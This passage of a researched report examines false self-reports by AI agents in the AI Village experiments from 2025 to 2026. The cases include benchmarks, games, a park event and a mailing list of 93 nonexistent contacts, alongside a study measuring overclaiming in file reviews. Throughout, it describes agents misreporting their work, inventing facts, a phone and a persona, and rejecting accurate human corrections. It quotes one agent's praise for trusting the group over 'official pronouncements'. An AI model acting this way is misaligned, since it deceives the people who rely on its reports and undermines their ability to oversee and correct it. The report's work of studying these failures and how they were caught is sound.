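From 18 July to 12 August 2025 the agents had to design a benchmark, a set of standard tasks for measuring ability, and then test themselves on it. They spent the first ten days writing documents about the benchmark, until Binksmith asked them to start "doing stuff". According to AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, Claude Opus 4 then began building small web tools, about one every 25 minutes. It had completed 30 tests by 1 August and 50 by 7 August.

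In her review of 2025, Tekofsky writes that Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests but had done only a fraction of the work. Binksmith puts the number claimed at 95 and gives the example of a test that called for a podcast, where the agent wrote a script but didn't record it.

Both totals could be right, because Opus 4 could have kept claiming tests after it reached 50. But AI Digest's page gives about 95 as the total for all the agents, so either Binksmith or the summary may have attributed the figure wrongly. If Opus 4 did go from 50 to 95 after 7 August, it reported 45 tests in the last three working days. The agents ran for three hours a day, so it would have had 12 minutes per test, half the time it had been spending on a simple web tool.

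Tekofsky found that Opus 4 kept producing descriptions of documents instead of the documents themselves, and interfaces with no functionality. Opening the files would have revealed both problems. Opus 4 made a perfunctory attempt to test one interface, gave up, reported success and listed some extra features that didn't exist.

A description of a document can look much like the document itself, with a title, headings and a confident summary of each part, but a reader can't act on it. For example, nobody could carry out a training using only a description of what the training manual would cover. Similarly, a screenshot doesn't show whether a button works, so anyone checking an interface has to enter something, press the button and see whether the right result comes out.

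In the same weeks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had successfully programmed a controller for wheeled robots. It had no robot and had run no tests, so the replay contains no evidence that the program worked. Code like this can pass inspection if the reader only checks that the commands look plausible. A trial on a simulated robot would at least have shown whether the program started.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's "virtual stage" is a milder case. The task called for a design, and the agent produced an image and judged it a success. Tekofsky counts this as overreporting, though she thinks Gemini may have exaggerated less than the others. The dispute is about whether the image was good enough, which a reader can judge only by looking at it. Gemini also made a podcast and a video that Tekofsky calls low-quality, but the podcast was further along than Opus 4's script.

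o3 kept the agents' "Master Benchmark Scoresheet" and spent the time logging its teammates' progress instead of doing the tasks. Unless o3 had opened and tried each product, its entries only recorded the agents' claims and did not independently confirm them. Teammates would also have had trouble checking, because when the goal ended, many of the supposedly completed tests were in Google Docs that the other agents couldn't open.

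Kozobarich argues that agents with open-ended goals have no score to check, so they decide for themselves what counts as finished and often choose wrongly. The benchmark made this especially easy, because the agents wrote, took and marked the tests themselves. An agent that does have a score can still misread it. In the merchandise contest earlier that summer, Opus 4 claimed to have sold twice as many items as it had, which Binksmith attributed to an honest misreading of the sales dashboard. Counting the orders would have caught the error, whatever its cause.

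### A week of games without a win

On 18 August 2025 the staff asked seven agents to complete as many games as they could in a week, and by Binksmith's count they won none.

Claude Opus 4.1 reported a win at Mahjongg Solitaire, in which the player clears a pile of tiles by picking out matching pairs. Binksmith found that it had clicked on tiles that didn't match and eventually declared victory without removing any pairs. A recap on AI Digest's page about the contest, evidently from the same agent, mentions 144 tiles and 15 available matches, but claims only "good progress matching pairs". That is also false, and a screenshot from the end of the session is enough to check it, because one match would have left 142 tiles on the board.

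Claude Opus 4 announced that it had won Minesweeper, a game in which the player has to uncover every safe square on a grid and marks suspected mines with flags. The agent said that it had flagged all ten mines and that the counter of unflagged mines stood at 000. Binksmith's screenshot shows four flags and a counter at 006, which is what the counter should show when four of ten flags have been placed.

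Reports of partial progress were no more reliable. Opus 4.1 claimed to have advanced significantly in the strategy game *Heroes of History*, but it was still at the start of the tutorial. It also gave up on several Sudoku puzzles, reporting that it had completed about 70 percent of each before reaching a contradiction. It blamed the puzzles, but Binksmith saw many logical errors in its play. If its entries were wrong, it had filled in about 70 percent of each grid but may have solved far less.

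The agents made some real progress. Opus 4 solved one of the six word puzzles in a game of Hurdle and reached a tile of 256 in *2048*, where the player doubles numbered tiles until one reaches 2,048. Binksmith named it the most impressive player for this. Tekofsky later called its performance the contest's only "skillful" win. That is consistent with Binksmith's count of zero wins only if Tekofsky counted the one solved word as a win and Binksmith didn't count the unfinished game of Hurdle.

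### What the timeline made of these claims

Each goal has a short timeline entry and a longer page, both machine-written. The table compares the two with what Binksmith and Tekofsky found.

| Reported work | Machine-written summary | Staff finding |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4's benchmark tests | It "blazed through 50+ benchmarks" and built "functional prototypes" | A fraction of the work done; some interfaces had no functions |
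| 3.7 Sonnet's robot software | An "impressive" operating system for autonomous robots | A controller with no tests and no robot |
| Opus 4.1's Mahjongg game | Finished, and probably enough to win the contest | No pair matched |
| Opus 4's Minesweeper game | Completed in 108 seconds | Four of ten mines flagged |

The robot software is probably the same project in both accounts, though the names differ. The other rows plainly describe the same events.

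Someone who doubted Opus 4.1's announcement could have found the win in both the timeline and the full page it links to. But these summaries are based on what agents announce in the chat, so neither independently confirms the win. It is safest to read "completed" in a summary as "the agent announced that it had completed this".

Some of the mistakes can be found without watching a replay. The page on the games contest credits Opus 4.1 with completing two games, the second of which is *2048*, but its best tile was 256, three doublings short of the 2048 tile needed to win. The next sentence correctly describes the same result by Opus 4 as progress. The timeline's entry for the following week reports that Opus 4 "mastered" *2048* by making its "first 128 tile", although it had made a 256 tile the week before.

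The summaries can also shortchange an agent. Opus 4's best score in *2048* was 3,036 according to Binksmith and 2,704 according to AI Digest's page, and 3.7 Sonnet's was 3,076 against 2,944. A reader can't simply mark every claim down by a fixed amount. (Binksmith's article has a small slip of its own here: it puts 3.7 Sonnet one point ahead of Opus 4, and the difference is 40.)

### An experiment without its conditions

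In September 2025 the agents spent two weeks on what was meant to be an experiment on how far people trust recommendations from an AI. They recruited 39 people and collected real answers through a survey, but the project wasn't an experiment. A checker who opened the survey, filled it in and counted the responses would have found nothing wrong.

The agents had planned an experiment comparing groups of people under 18 different treatments, or conditions. Each condition had five scenarios, making 90 versions of the material. They wanted 126 participants, or seven per condition. The survey asked for the last digit of each person's birth year, which was supposed to determine their condition. But Opus 4.1, which built the survey, never added the step that used the digit to assign conditions, so there were no groups to compare.

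The agents discovered this on the last day, when Opus 4.1 exported the data and found no assignments in it. They could have caught it earlier, in a pilot where Opus 4.1, 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all tried the survey. Opus 4.1 then ran statistics on the three responses and worried that the sample was biased because everybody in it was young. Filling in the survey twice with different digits would have shown whether the digits changed anything.

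In its final report, one agent called the gap an "unrecoverable data collection error". The wording suggests the survey had produced the assignments and somebody lost them, but they never existed.

GPT-5 made a survey for the same project that, in Tekofsky's view, made a lot more sense than Opus 4.1's. But it promised participants payment and referred to an ethics review board, and the agents had no money to pay them and no such board. GPT-5 never shared the survey. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's screening questionnaire, for an earlier version of the plan, also promised participants a lot. The staff eventually intervened to stop the agents from misleading participants about money, ethics approval and confidentiality. The agents could hardly offer confidentiality, because the experiment publishes nearly everything. As with the emails to charities, a checker has to test each statement in such a document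 separately.

The machine-written page about this experiment describes the same central failure as the staff do. This is probably because the agents had found the failure themselves and discussed it openly, so the summary had an accurate source. For the same reason, admissions of failure in the timeline are generally more trustworthy than claims of success.

### Unplayed chess moves and unread files in 2026

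According to a comment on Redwood Research's blog, apparently by the Village's staff, agents in a January 2026 hacking contest simply marked tasks as completed. However, AI Digest's *Hack the OWASP Juice Shop hacking playground* (2026) credits two of them with perfect scores.

The agents returned to games for four days in June 2026, with instructions to beat the hardest one they could without writing code or using solvers. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have a forced mate (a series of moves that leads to checkmate whatever the opponent does) against the chess program Stockfish, but it never played the moves. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) attributes this to commands that timed out. A chess engine could check the claim from the position on the board, but even a correct claim would not make the unfinished game a win.

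DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed a victory in *Hunt the Wumpus*, a text game in which the player shoots arrows through a cave at a hidden monster. The agent had entered an invalid command, which made the arrow fly at random, and the arrow killed the monster. The agent technically won, but the result is very weak evidence that it could achieve its goal of beating a hard game.

The same page lists many other wins, including twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, at least thirteen for Claude Haiku 4.5, and one for Claude Opus 4.8 against Stockfish at level 4. Models had improved a lot since the previous August, so a jump from zero wins is believable. But the same kind of page had credited Opus 4.1 with winning Mahjongg, and Haiku 4.5 often announces success before checking it. Opus 4.6's wins in old text adventures are the easiest to confirm, because those games keep score. It reportedly got all 400 points in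 *Infidel* and all 350 in *Colossal Cave Adventure*, and the replay should show those totals.

An agent that really won a game may have had a program pick its moves. The staff banned solvers that week because many agents had used them the week before. Tekofsky found that the only checkmates in a 2025 chess tournament came from agents that had let the chess engine Stockfish choose their moves. A checker can't see this from the final position and has to look at how the agent picked each move.

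Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how common such reports are outside the Village when agents review files. They gave twelve recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, five review jobs, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. Each model could take in all the files at once, and the instructions asked it to explain how it had scoped its review. Software then compared the files with the log of what the agent had opened. The standard was lenient, since a file counted as opened if the log contained one distinctive line from it.

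In 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68 percent, the agent had left at least one file untouched. The final reports on those incomplete reviews divided as follows:

- In 409, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review.
- In 213, it made no such claim but didn't disclose the gap.
- In 152, it admitted that it hadn't covered everything.

By this count, 80 percent of the incomplete reviews came with a misleading report, with individual models ranging from 59 to 96 percent. A language model judged the wording of the reports, so the split between the categories is less certain than the count of unopened files. The figures also cover only file reviews, so they aren't an error rate for the whole Village. But nobody had sabotaged the tools or pressed the agents to lie, and the mismatch between report and log is the same kind that the staff found in Opus 4's benchmark tests a year earlier.

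Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A client who relied on the false claim would therefore have been more likely to approve work with a serious fault.

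## Reports of event arrangements

Most event arrangements require somebody outside to agree. A venue has to accept the booking, and guests have to say they are coming. An agent's computer can show that the agent asked, but the answer has to come from the other party. A false report is therefore easy to test when there is a named person or business to ask, and harder to test when the agent refers to something nobody else would know about, such as a mailing list.

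The agents worked on their first event from 16 May to 18 June 2025 (Days 45 to 78). They wanted to write the story *Resonance* and celebrate it with 100 people in person. o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on it throughout. The fourth agent was first GPT-4.1, then o4-mini and, from 23 May, Claude Opus 4. AI Digest's timeline misleadingly lists the goal at "48 agent hours". That figure counts clock hours, since the Village ran for two hours on each of the period's 24 weekdays. With four agents running, the event took about 192 agent-hours.

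### The budget and the venue

The agents had no money for an event. On 15 May, the day before the goal's official start, o3 found three venues on the rental site Peerspace for $460 to $920. According to AI Digest, when somebody asked about payment, o3 proposed charging "the shared Agent Village credit card". Binksmith replied the same day that there was no such card, and the agents turned to crowdfunding and ticket sales.

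Despite Binksmith's correction, o3 invented a budget in the first hours of the new goal and used it to start looking for a venue in the Bay Area, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the staff's account of the event. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, Binksmith put the imaginary budget at about $2,000. That is close to the $1,984 that the agents had just raised for charity, so the figure may have come from that money, which wasn't theirs to spend. The correction had ruled out only the credit card, so an agent that noted it could still assume that there was money somewhere else.

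Asking which account held the money would have exposed the problem on the first day. Instead, it came out when Claude 3.7 Sonnet negotiated with a venue by email and learned that it cost $7,500. AI Digest's page on the goal identifies the venue as the Melody SF and gives a range of $7,500 to $15,500. Even the lower price was nearly four times the imaginary budget. (Binksmith said in the interview that no real venue had replied, but the quote shows that at least one did.)

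The staff also counted the agents' emails to venues. In 26 days, Claude Opus 4 sent four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three and o3, whose main task was to secure a venue, sent one. The 26 days match the period from 16 May to 10 June, which included 18 working days, or 36 hours of running time. The group therefore sent, on average, one email every four and a half hours of running time.

Binksmith recalls that the agents, meanwhile, ranked expensive venues in spreadsheets and checked that each had wheelchair access and the right audiovisual connections. They also researched public buildings, and o3 found one that seated 280 people but required an application 30 days ahead. An accurate session recap of this research could still have suggested that a booking was close. The sent folder would have been a better guide to progress, because it showed how few venues the agents had asked.

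After the $7,500 quote, the agents looked for free venues. Most required permits or charitable status, or didn't fit the agents' schedule. The Oakland public library had a suitable free room, but the library closed at 5:30 p.m. on Saturdays and the agents planned to start at 7.

On 10 June (Day 70), Binksmith told the agents to stop looking and pick a public park, without a permit. o3 immediately chose Dolores Park in San Francisco. An agent could make this arrangement alone because it no longer needed anyone to accept a booking.

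### The telephone

Before the move to the park, the Oakland library had not answered the agents' emails, and Opus 4 concluded that somebody would have to call. The agents couldn't speak or listen. They could in theory have connected speech software to an internet phone service, but none had. Opus 4 realized that it couldn't make the call, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed the staff asking them to make it. o3 told the others that it was taking care of the calls. By Tekofsky's account, o3 insisted that it had a phone and that the entire team could rely on it.

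Ten minutes after Sonnet's email, a viewer in the chat offered to make the call, then pointed out that the agents could book the room online. If Sonnet had relied on o3, the group would have kept waiting for a call that none of them could make. The agents still wanted to phone other venues, so they tried to open accounts with Zoom, TextNow, Google Voice and Twilio. They would have had little reason to do this if one of them had a working phone.

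o3 was still making the claim after the search for a venue ended. Larissa Schiavo, who eventually read the story to the audience, recounts in *PRIMARY HOPE* that o3 kept insisting it could call her, and even that it could go to the park and read the story itself. At one point it claimed that it had a cell phone and that its name was Olivia Zhao.

The agents had chosen human pen names after a viewer suggested that venues might be treating emails signed "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" as spam. According to Binksmith, the others then began calling o3 Olivia in their own chat. By the time of the event, o3 was presenting Olivia to an outsider as its real name and claiming to have a phone, which would fit the human persona.

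Binksmith also remembers an agent, which he doesn't name, announcing that it was on the phone with his colleague Zak at that moment. This is easier to disprove than a general claim to have a phone, because Zak would know whether he was on a call. To check the general claim, someone could look on the agent's computer for an account or program that it could use to make calls.

### The list of 93 contacts

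Once the agents had a park, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a sign-up form and began publicizing the event on Twitter. Then o3 mentioned a mailing list of 93 people and its "personal alumni slack", apparently a group on the chat service Slack. AI Digest's recap describes both as inventions. o3 told Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, which it named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" and left empty.

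The empty file made the false claim harder to dismiss. Until then, the list had existed only in what o3 wrote. Now there was a file whose name described the list, and an agent could find it without opening it. The word "export" also implied that the names had come from somewhere else, so an agent that opened the file could mistake it for a failed copy and look for the original.

All four agents joined the search. According to AI Digest's page on the goal, they spent hours looking through Google Drive, and o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that were not there. A SHA-256 hash is a string of 64 characters that a program calculates from a file's contents, usually to check whether two copies are identical. Calculating a hash requires the file, so o3 must have either made these up or taken them from something else.

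A hash, like o4-mini's word count for the *Resonance* draft, is convincing because people normally get it from the file itself. A checker can test it by asking for the file and recalculating the hash. The checker may also recognize the hash of an empty file, which always begins with "e3b0c442".

Over the course of the search the agents produced several substitutes for the list:

| Agent | What it produced | What was behind it |
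|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A file named as an export of 93 contacts | Nothing |
| o3 | Hashes for the missing files | No such files |
| Claude Opus 4 | A list "rebuilt" from its mailbox | The agents themselves and the Village's help desk |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A similar rebuilt list | The same kind of contacts, plus three venue addresses |
| o3 | A later addition | Some media outlets around San Francisco |

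A checker who had caught the empty file could still have accepted the rebuilt lists, because they contained addresses. Counting the entries would have shown far fewer than 93, and checking how each person came to be listed would have shown that none was a prospective guest.

o3's claim spread through the agents' memory files. In the podcast interview, Binksmith explained that when o3 announced it had found something out, the other agents wrote it down as fact. From then on, each of them met the list in its own notes at every step. An agent that compared its notes with its teammates' would have found four records in agreement, all of which went back to o3. The agents' claims about Heifer International spread in much the same way later that year.

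Several viewers repeatedly told the agents that the file had never existed, but the agents kept searching. On 13 June (Day 73), Binksmith wrote to the agents. He had heard that they believed their sign-up form had received responses that were then lost, and he told them "categorically that this is incorrect". He thought one agent had hallucinated the responses and all of them had then recorded the false claim in memory.

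AI Digest's page presents his message as a correction about the list, but the message describes lost form responses. The agents' belief had evidently changed. The new version was harder to disprove by searching, because lost responses would also leave nothing to find. Only somebody who could see the form's history or who ran the accounts could rule it out.

Kozobarich describes agents who spent a day searching for a nonexistent document and took the humans' correction for gaslighting. This may well be a different episode.

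AI Digest's two accounts disagree about when the search took place. The goal page has it on 3 June (Day 63), a week before the agents chose the park. The staff's recap places it after the park and the sign-up form. The staff's order is more likely to be right, for several reasons:

- The goal page's own entry quotes Binksmith's message, which is dated ten days after the entry.
- His message concerns responses to a sign-up form, and the recap has Sonnet making the form after the choice of park.
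- According to the recap, the agents gave up after four days. If they had started on 3 June, they would have finished on 6 June, and Binksmith would have had no need to write a week later.

Four working days also fit between 10 June, when o3 picked the park, and the end of 16 June. The goal page has a smaller error of the same kind, listing Schiavo's offer to help under 16 June when she dates it to the 17th. o3 may still have first mentioned a list around 3 June, before the main search. The chat transcript in AI Digest's dataset would settle this by showing the earliest message about 93 contacts.

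The staff's two figures for the lost time agree. The loss was four days according to the recap and more than eight hours of every agent's time according to Tekofsky, and four days at two hours a day is eight hours. For four agents, that makes at least 32 agent-hours, or a sixth of all the time they had for the event. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the agents were also working on sign-up links that week. Even so, they could have avoided most of the loss by asking o3 where it had seen the list.

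### The sign-up form

The sign-up form was real, but at first the public couldn't use it. On 11 June the agents made several forms, none of which worked for outsiders. o3 kept posting shortened links that led to "not found" errors, until viewers taught the agents to paste links with Ctrl-V instead of typing them from memory. Later a human told Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the form was broken, and Sonnet began fixing it. o3 also tried to create an invitation on Partiful, a site for organizing parties, but got stuck when the site required it to verify a phone number by text message.

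The agents searched for 93 contacts who didn't exist. A few days later, on 16 June, they believed that nobody had signed up for the event, which was two days away. Opus 4 then opened the form and found eight responses.

Binksmith's message may have contributed to this. He had told the agents that no responses had been lost, and an agent shortening its notes could easily have turned that into "no responses". The simpler explanation is that none of the agents had looked at the form. "Nobody has signed up" is a claim about what a form contains, even though it sounds like an admission of failure. A checker who accepted it because it was bad news could have cancelled an event that people were planning to attend.

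### The facilitator and the missing guide

The staff had found somebody to livestream the event, but the agents had to find someone to run it on site. Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up, and both said yes. Sonnet also asked on Twitter, and Schiavo volunteered on 17 June. She worked with Eleos AI Research, an organization that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. The agents had better evidence for this arrangement than for anything else they needed, because people outside the Village had agreed in writing.

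Sonnet replied to Schiavo within 15 minutes with the exact spot in the park, the starting time and her duties. It told her to expect 20 to 25 people and said the agents had a "comprehensive facilitation guide with step-by-step instructions".

The agents never produced the guide. Schiavo asked for it at 1:25 p.m. and again at 2:36 p.m., not realizing that they had stopped running for the day. They started running again at 6 p.m. on the day of the event, an hour before it began. Eight minutes later she received the story slides, two posters and a QR code. The code didn't work, probably because Opus 4 had made it from the wrong file, a mistake the staff describe in their recap.

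Sonnet had offered a guide to make the job straightforward for a first-time facilitator, but the facilitator, who was new to the role, had to manage without it. The guide may have been somewhere in the agents' accounts, but this is unconfirmed. Asking Sonnet to attach it to its first email would have tested whether it existed while the agents were still running.

Schiavo had decided to go to the park before any of this reached her. She brought a laptop and her own satellite internet because she knew the park had poor cell service. This part of the plan worked because the agents had recruited someone who kept her word and could improvise, not because of the agents' own work.

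### What happened in the park

The staff counted 23 people at the open gathering in the park. Schiavo puts the number at "20-odd" in one place and "25 or so" in another. The turnout was less than a quarter of the agents' target but within the range that Sonnet had given Schiavo the day before.

Most of those present were people Schiavo knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, although one attendee said they had flown in from Austin, Texas. Some of these guests may have come because of her, and the sign-up form alone doesn't show which ones did. The attendance figure therefore doesn't measure the reach of the agents' publicity.

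After the audience voted at the story's first branching point, the next section in the slides made no sense. Nobody had caught this earlier. Schiavo asked the agents for help in the chat, and they edited the slides while everybody waited. Opening the slides beforehand would have shown that they existed, but to find this fault, someone would have had to follow each branch as a reader would.

The accounts also differ on the second vote. According to Schiavo, the audience voted for the hero to give up and join the authorities, but according to the goal page, they chose to trust the hero's friend Maya. Schiavo's version is more likely to be right, because she was counting the votes and the page is machine-written. She announced the first count aloud so that the livestream would capture it, and a recording could show the result of the second.

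After the reading, the agents decided to thank Schiavo with food, and she suggested cheese pizza. They tried to order from one delivery site after another without a credit card. Meanwhile, a man from a nearby running group offered the audience leftover cheese pizza. Schiavo and the staff counted three pizzas, while imago, a viewer who was there, counted two. imago told Opus 4 in the chat that it hadn't ordered anything.

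Without that message, it would have looked as if the agents had supplied the pizza. The log contained attempts to order cheese pizza, and cheese pizza arrived minutes later. If Opus 4 had claimed to have fed the guests, the claim would have been false but consistent with the log and what the guests ate. Only an order confirmation, or someone who had met the runners, could show where the food came from.

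Binksmith said in his interview that the people in the park saw mainly the finished result, most of which worked. They couldn't have known about the imaginary budget or the four-day search for a list. A successful event doesn't show that earlier reports about it were true. The agents' later reports also needed checking. For example, o3 announced the result of a vote among attendees without looking at the responses.

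When the agents later proposed a follow-up event with cake, Schiavo offered $100 for supplies, with a further $250 from Eleos. Unlike the credit card, this money was offered in writing by named people.

### The June 2026 event

A year later, on 8 June 2026 (Day 433), the staff asked another group of agents to organize an event in San Francisco. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* gives a machine-written account of it. The staff assigned Schiavo to help from the start. She offered the agents two venues, they picked The Fold, and she signed the rental agreement. By the middle of the first afternoon, the venue was paid for and the event had a date, 13 June. The agents in 2025 had worked on this for 26 days without getting that far.

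Anyone who doubted the booking could check the signed agreement or ask the human who signed it. The agreement didn't guarantee that the agents' materials were accurate, and they at first put the venue on 29th Street instead of 26th. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the error before it went onto the flyers.

The organizers also tested much more in advance. Claude Fable 5, which joined on the second day, went through the materials as "Sam", a shy guest with no technical knowledge who wouldn't ask for help. It found a schedule sign with out-of-date times, a broken web page and an activity where guests could get stuck. The agents fixed these the same day. On 12 June, Schiavo went to the venue and tried the slides, Wi-Fi, projector, microphones and QR codes. She also sent a test entry from the room to a web page where guests could post what they had made. Fable 5 declared only after these checks that everything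 worked in the actual room.

Better models are at most part of the explanation. Unlike the 2025 group, the newer agents had a paid venue and an experienced organizer who could visit it. They also had a command that read their messages aloud, so an agent's claim that it could speak to guests was now true. Before calling a claim about an agent's abilities false, a checker needs to know which tools the agent had when it made the claim.

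Some arrangements failed despite the preparation. Just before the event, the staff announced that Fable 5 would not take part, because Anthropic had suspended access to the model after a US government export control directive. A report from the day before that Fable 5 was coming would have been true at the time but out of date after the announcement.

The live program also went less smoothly than the rehearsal. On 11 June, four agents performed one of their routines without a mistake in under two and a half minutes. At the event two days later, Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond to its first cue because it was updating its memory, and Kimi K2.6, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell silent during the routine that had gone well in rehearsal. The report of a clean rehearsal was accurate, but it was weak evidence of how the agents would respond to cues from a person in a busy room.

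Later, a guest called Toshi held a coat hanger up to the camera and asked the agents what it was. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified it as a utility knife, GPT-5.5 as cloth or a strap, and Opus 4.8 as a blank white rectangle. Because the answers conflicted, the audience could tell that at least two were wrong before learning what the object was. The four agents of 2025 had all agreed that their list existed, so there was no such disagreement to warn anyone.

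In June 2026, more than 70 people said on Partiful that they would come, and 15 did. Two days before the 2025 event, the agents had seen eight sign-ups, and 23 people attended. So even an accurate count of sign-ups was a poor guide to attendance. An agent that told a caterer to expect "over 70 guests" in June 2026 would have ordered more than four times as much food as the guests needed.

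## How teammates, viewers and staff found and corrected false reports

Other agents, members of the public and Village staff have all caught false reports. Their success depended more on what they checked than on who they were. Someone who opened the right web page could correct an agent that had spent all morning on the matter. Agents that only discussed a claim in the chat tended to end up believing it.

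| Who checked | The claim | What they looked at | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 had won a vote on its leadership | The votes | 9 of 13 against o3 |
| o3 | Customers of Claude Opus 4's shop got 38.5 percent off | The shop's checkout | No discount |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 had drafts of translated first-aid guides | The drafts | English text with a language tag |
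| Ashika, a reader | Claude Opus 4.5 had only imagined replying to a comment | The comment thread | Two replies |
| Kira, a reader | Statements in a blog post by Opus 4.5 | The published post | Seven errors |
| Staff | A charity had adopted the agents' benefits tool | Emails and memory files | Two rejections |

### When a teammate's agreement counts

A teammate's agreement is evidence for a claim only if the teammate would have objected to a false one. For most claims in the Village, that means the teammate must have opened the file, form or sent folder in question. Three agents believed that o3 had a list of 93 contacts, which o3 had invented. None of them had seen the list, so their agreement was not evidence that it existed. Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement", the tendency of language models to go along with what they are told.

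According to AI Digest's *o3*, other agents in the Village agreed to 96 percent of o3's 192 requests and carried out 71 percent of the ones they agreed to, leaving about 50 promised jobs undone. These figures cover requests, not factual claims, but when agents agree to nearly everything, their agreement gives little information.

Two confirmations can also come from one source. Kozobarich describes *Agents of Chaos*, an experiment outside the Village in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them. Both relied on the same sign of identity and treated their agreement as a second check, but an attacker might have controlled that sign, so their method could easily have given the wrong answer.

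Agreement can even outweigh a good record. In 2026 the agents built a role-playing game in which each secretly rolled a virtual die every day. Anyone who rolled a one became a saboteur and had to slip a reference to an egg into the game's code. According to Kozobarich, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in a progress update that it had rolled a one. Opus 4.5 pointed this out, Sonnet 4.5 denied it, and Claude Opus 4.6 posted the timestamped logs.

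Despite the logs, Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents looked for the message and couldn't find it, although it was there, and Opus 4.5 apologized for "amplifying unverified information". By the end of the day, the firm denial and the failed searches had led the group to stop trusting a true report.

The game produced two more mistaken verdicts. A DeepSeek agent turned the untidy indentation in GPT-5's code into a string of Es and Gs and decided it was a coded egg, and the group voted GPT-5 out. The agents also voted out the copy of Opus 4.5 that runs on Claude Code, after it had a technical failure. The next day the staff confirmed that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them noted in its memory that the Claude Code copy had been "falsely claiming platform issues", a false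 accusation that it would keep reading as fact.

### Teammates who opened the record

While the agents were organizing their first event in 2025, o3 took the lead, and viewers in the chat urged the group to hold an election. Claude 3.7 Sonnet voted to keep o3, Claude Opus 4 voted against, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the vote because it was stuck in a computer session. o3 concluded that it should stay on by default. Viewers then encouraged the agents to hold a public vote. When they asked for the result, o3 made one up in its own favor without checking, according to Tekofsky. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the count and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3, and o3 gave up the position.

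Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an unlikely agent to make this correction. It had itself voted for o3, and a few weeks later it made false claims about its own online shop. In the autumn, according to AI Digest's *Give each other therapy*, it admitted to putting team harmony and consensus ahead of solving problems. But its count doesn't depend on its honesty, because anyone else who opened the responses would have reached the same number.

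o3 invented the result of that vote, but it later tested Opus 4's supposed discount at the shop's checkout and published its finding as "No, Opus Doesn't Have a 38.5% Discount". The two agents were competing for profit, so o3 had a motive to discredit the shop, but any customer could repeat the test. One checkout can't rule out a discount that only some buyers received. Opus 4's Printful order records should show what each customer paid, which would settle the question.

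Anyone who wants to watch o3's test will have trouble finding it. AI Digest puts it on Day 109 at 19:19, which can't be right:

- Day 109 was Saturday, 19 July 2025, and the agents didn't work on weekends.
- The contest had ended on Day 105. By Day 108 the agents had moved on to designing their benchmark, according to AI Digest's timeline.

The time of day is plausible, since the agents were then running from about 18:00 to 20:00 UTC. Opus 4 started writing its promotional articles after the staff clarified the rules on Day 93, so the test probably took place between Day 94 and Day 105 (4 to 15 July). If only the last digit on the page is wrong, the possible dates are Days 100, 101, 104 and 105. Telegraph displays the publication date on every page, so it should be possible to check the date on the article.

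o3 stepped down after the count, but Opus 4 kept promoting its discount despite the published correction. A shopper who found only Opus 4's articles would still have believed the discount claim.

In 2026, teammates caught some errors before they reached the public. That June, several agents built a website of first-aid guides, and Kimi K2.6 proposed adding drafts in Spanish, French and Hindi to reach 2.4 billion people. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 found that each line of the drafts was the original English with a tag such as "[ES]" in front. Even someone who knew no Spanish could have seen the problem by reading one line, though not by counting the drafts.

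A month earlier, the agents had been running YouTube channels. The staff stopped their initial rush of uploads because it was the opposite of what they wanted. According to AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 then watched its teammates' videos and criticized them scene by scene. This kind of review can reveal faults that an upload count cannot.

Sometimes a check shows that an agent did better than it reported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent July to November 2026 trying to gain Twitter followers and finished with 254. In its closing reflection, it wrote that it had started with 236, a gain of 18. Claude Opus 5 caught the error when it gave the reflection a "cold read", according to AI Digest. Sonnet 4.5 had actually started with 190 followers and gained 64.

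### What viewers and staff could see

Members of the public can watch replays and open anything the agents publish. The fan who wrote to Claude 3.7 Sonnet about its shop could therefore see that a landing page was missing. Kira publicly fact-checked "Better Ruins", a post on Claude Opus 4.5's blog, and listed seven errors. AI Digest reports that Opus 4.5 published a dated correction, and concludes that the agent works best when someone outside its own loop can correct it.

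The staff can investigate further. Tekofsky traced the source of the claims about Heifer International by comparing the outgoing emails with the charity's replies, the agents' reasoning and their memory files. An outsider who received one of the emails didn't have these records. Tekofsky's article appeared a week after the last of the emails went out on 14 November 2025, too late to stop a charity from believing an email it had already received.

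Agents don't always accept corrections from people, even from the staff. Viewers repeatedly told the agents that the list of 93 contacts didn't exist, but the agents kept searching for it. After agents mistook a similar correction for gaslighting, one of them wrote about the incident in a history of the Village. Kozobarich quotes the passage, which praises the agents because they "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". A newer agent that read this history would have learned to distrust people who had corrected the agents accurately.

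Corrections seem to work better when they point to something the agent can open. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could point to a count of votes, and Ashika could point to a comment thread with two replies. Someone who says a file never existed has nothing to show the agent, which can always search another folder. There are too few cases to establish this firmly, and Opus 4's response to the discount article is a counterexample.

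### The false alarm of 27 November 2025

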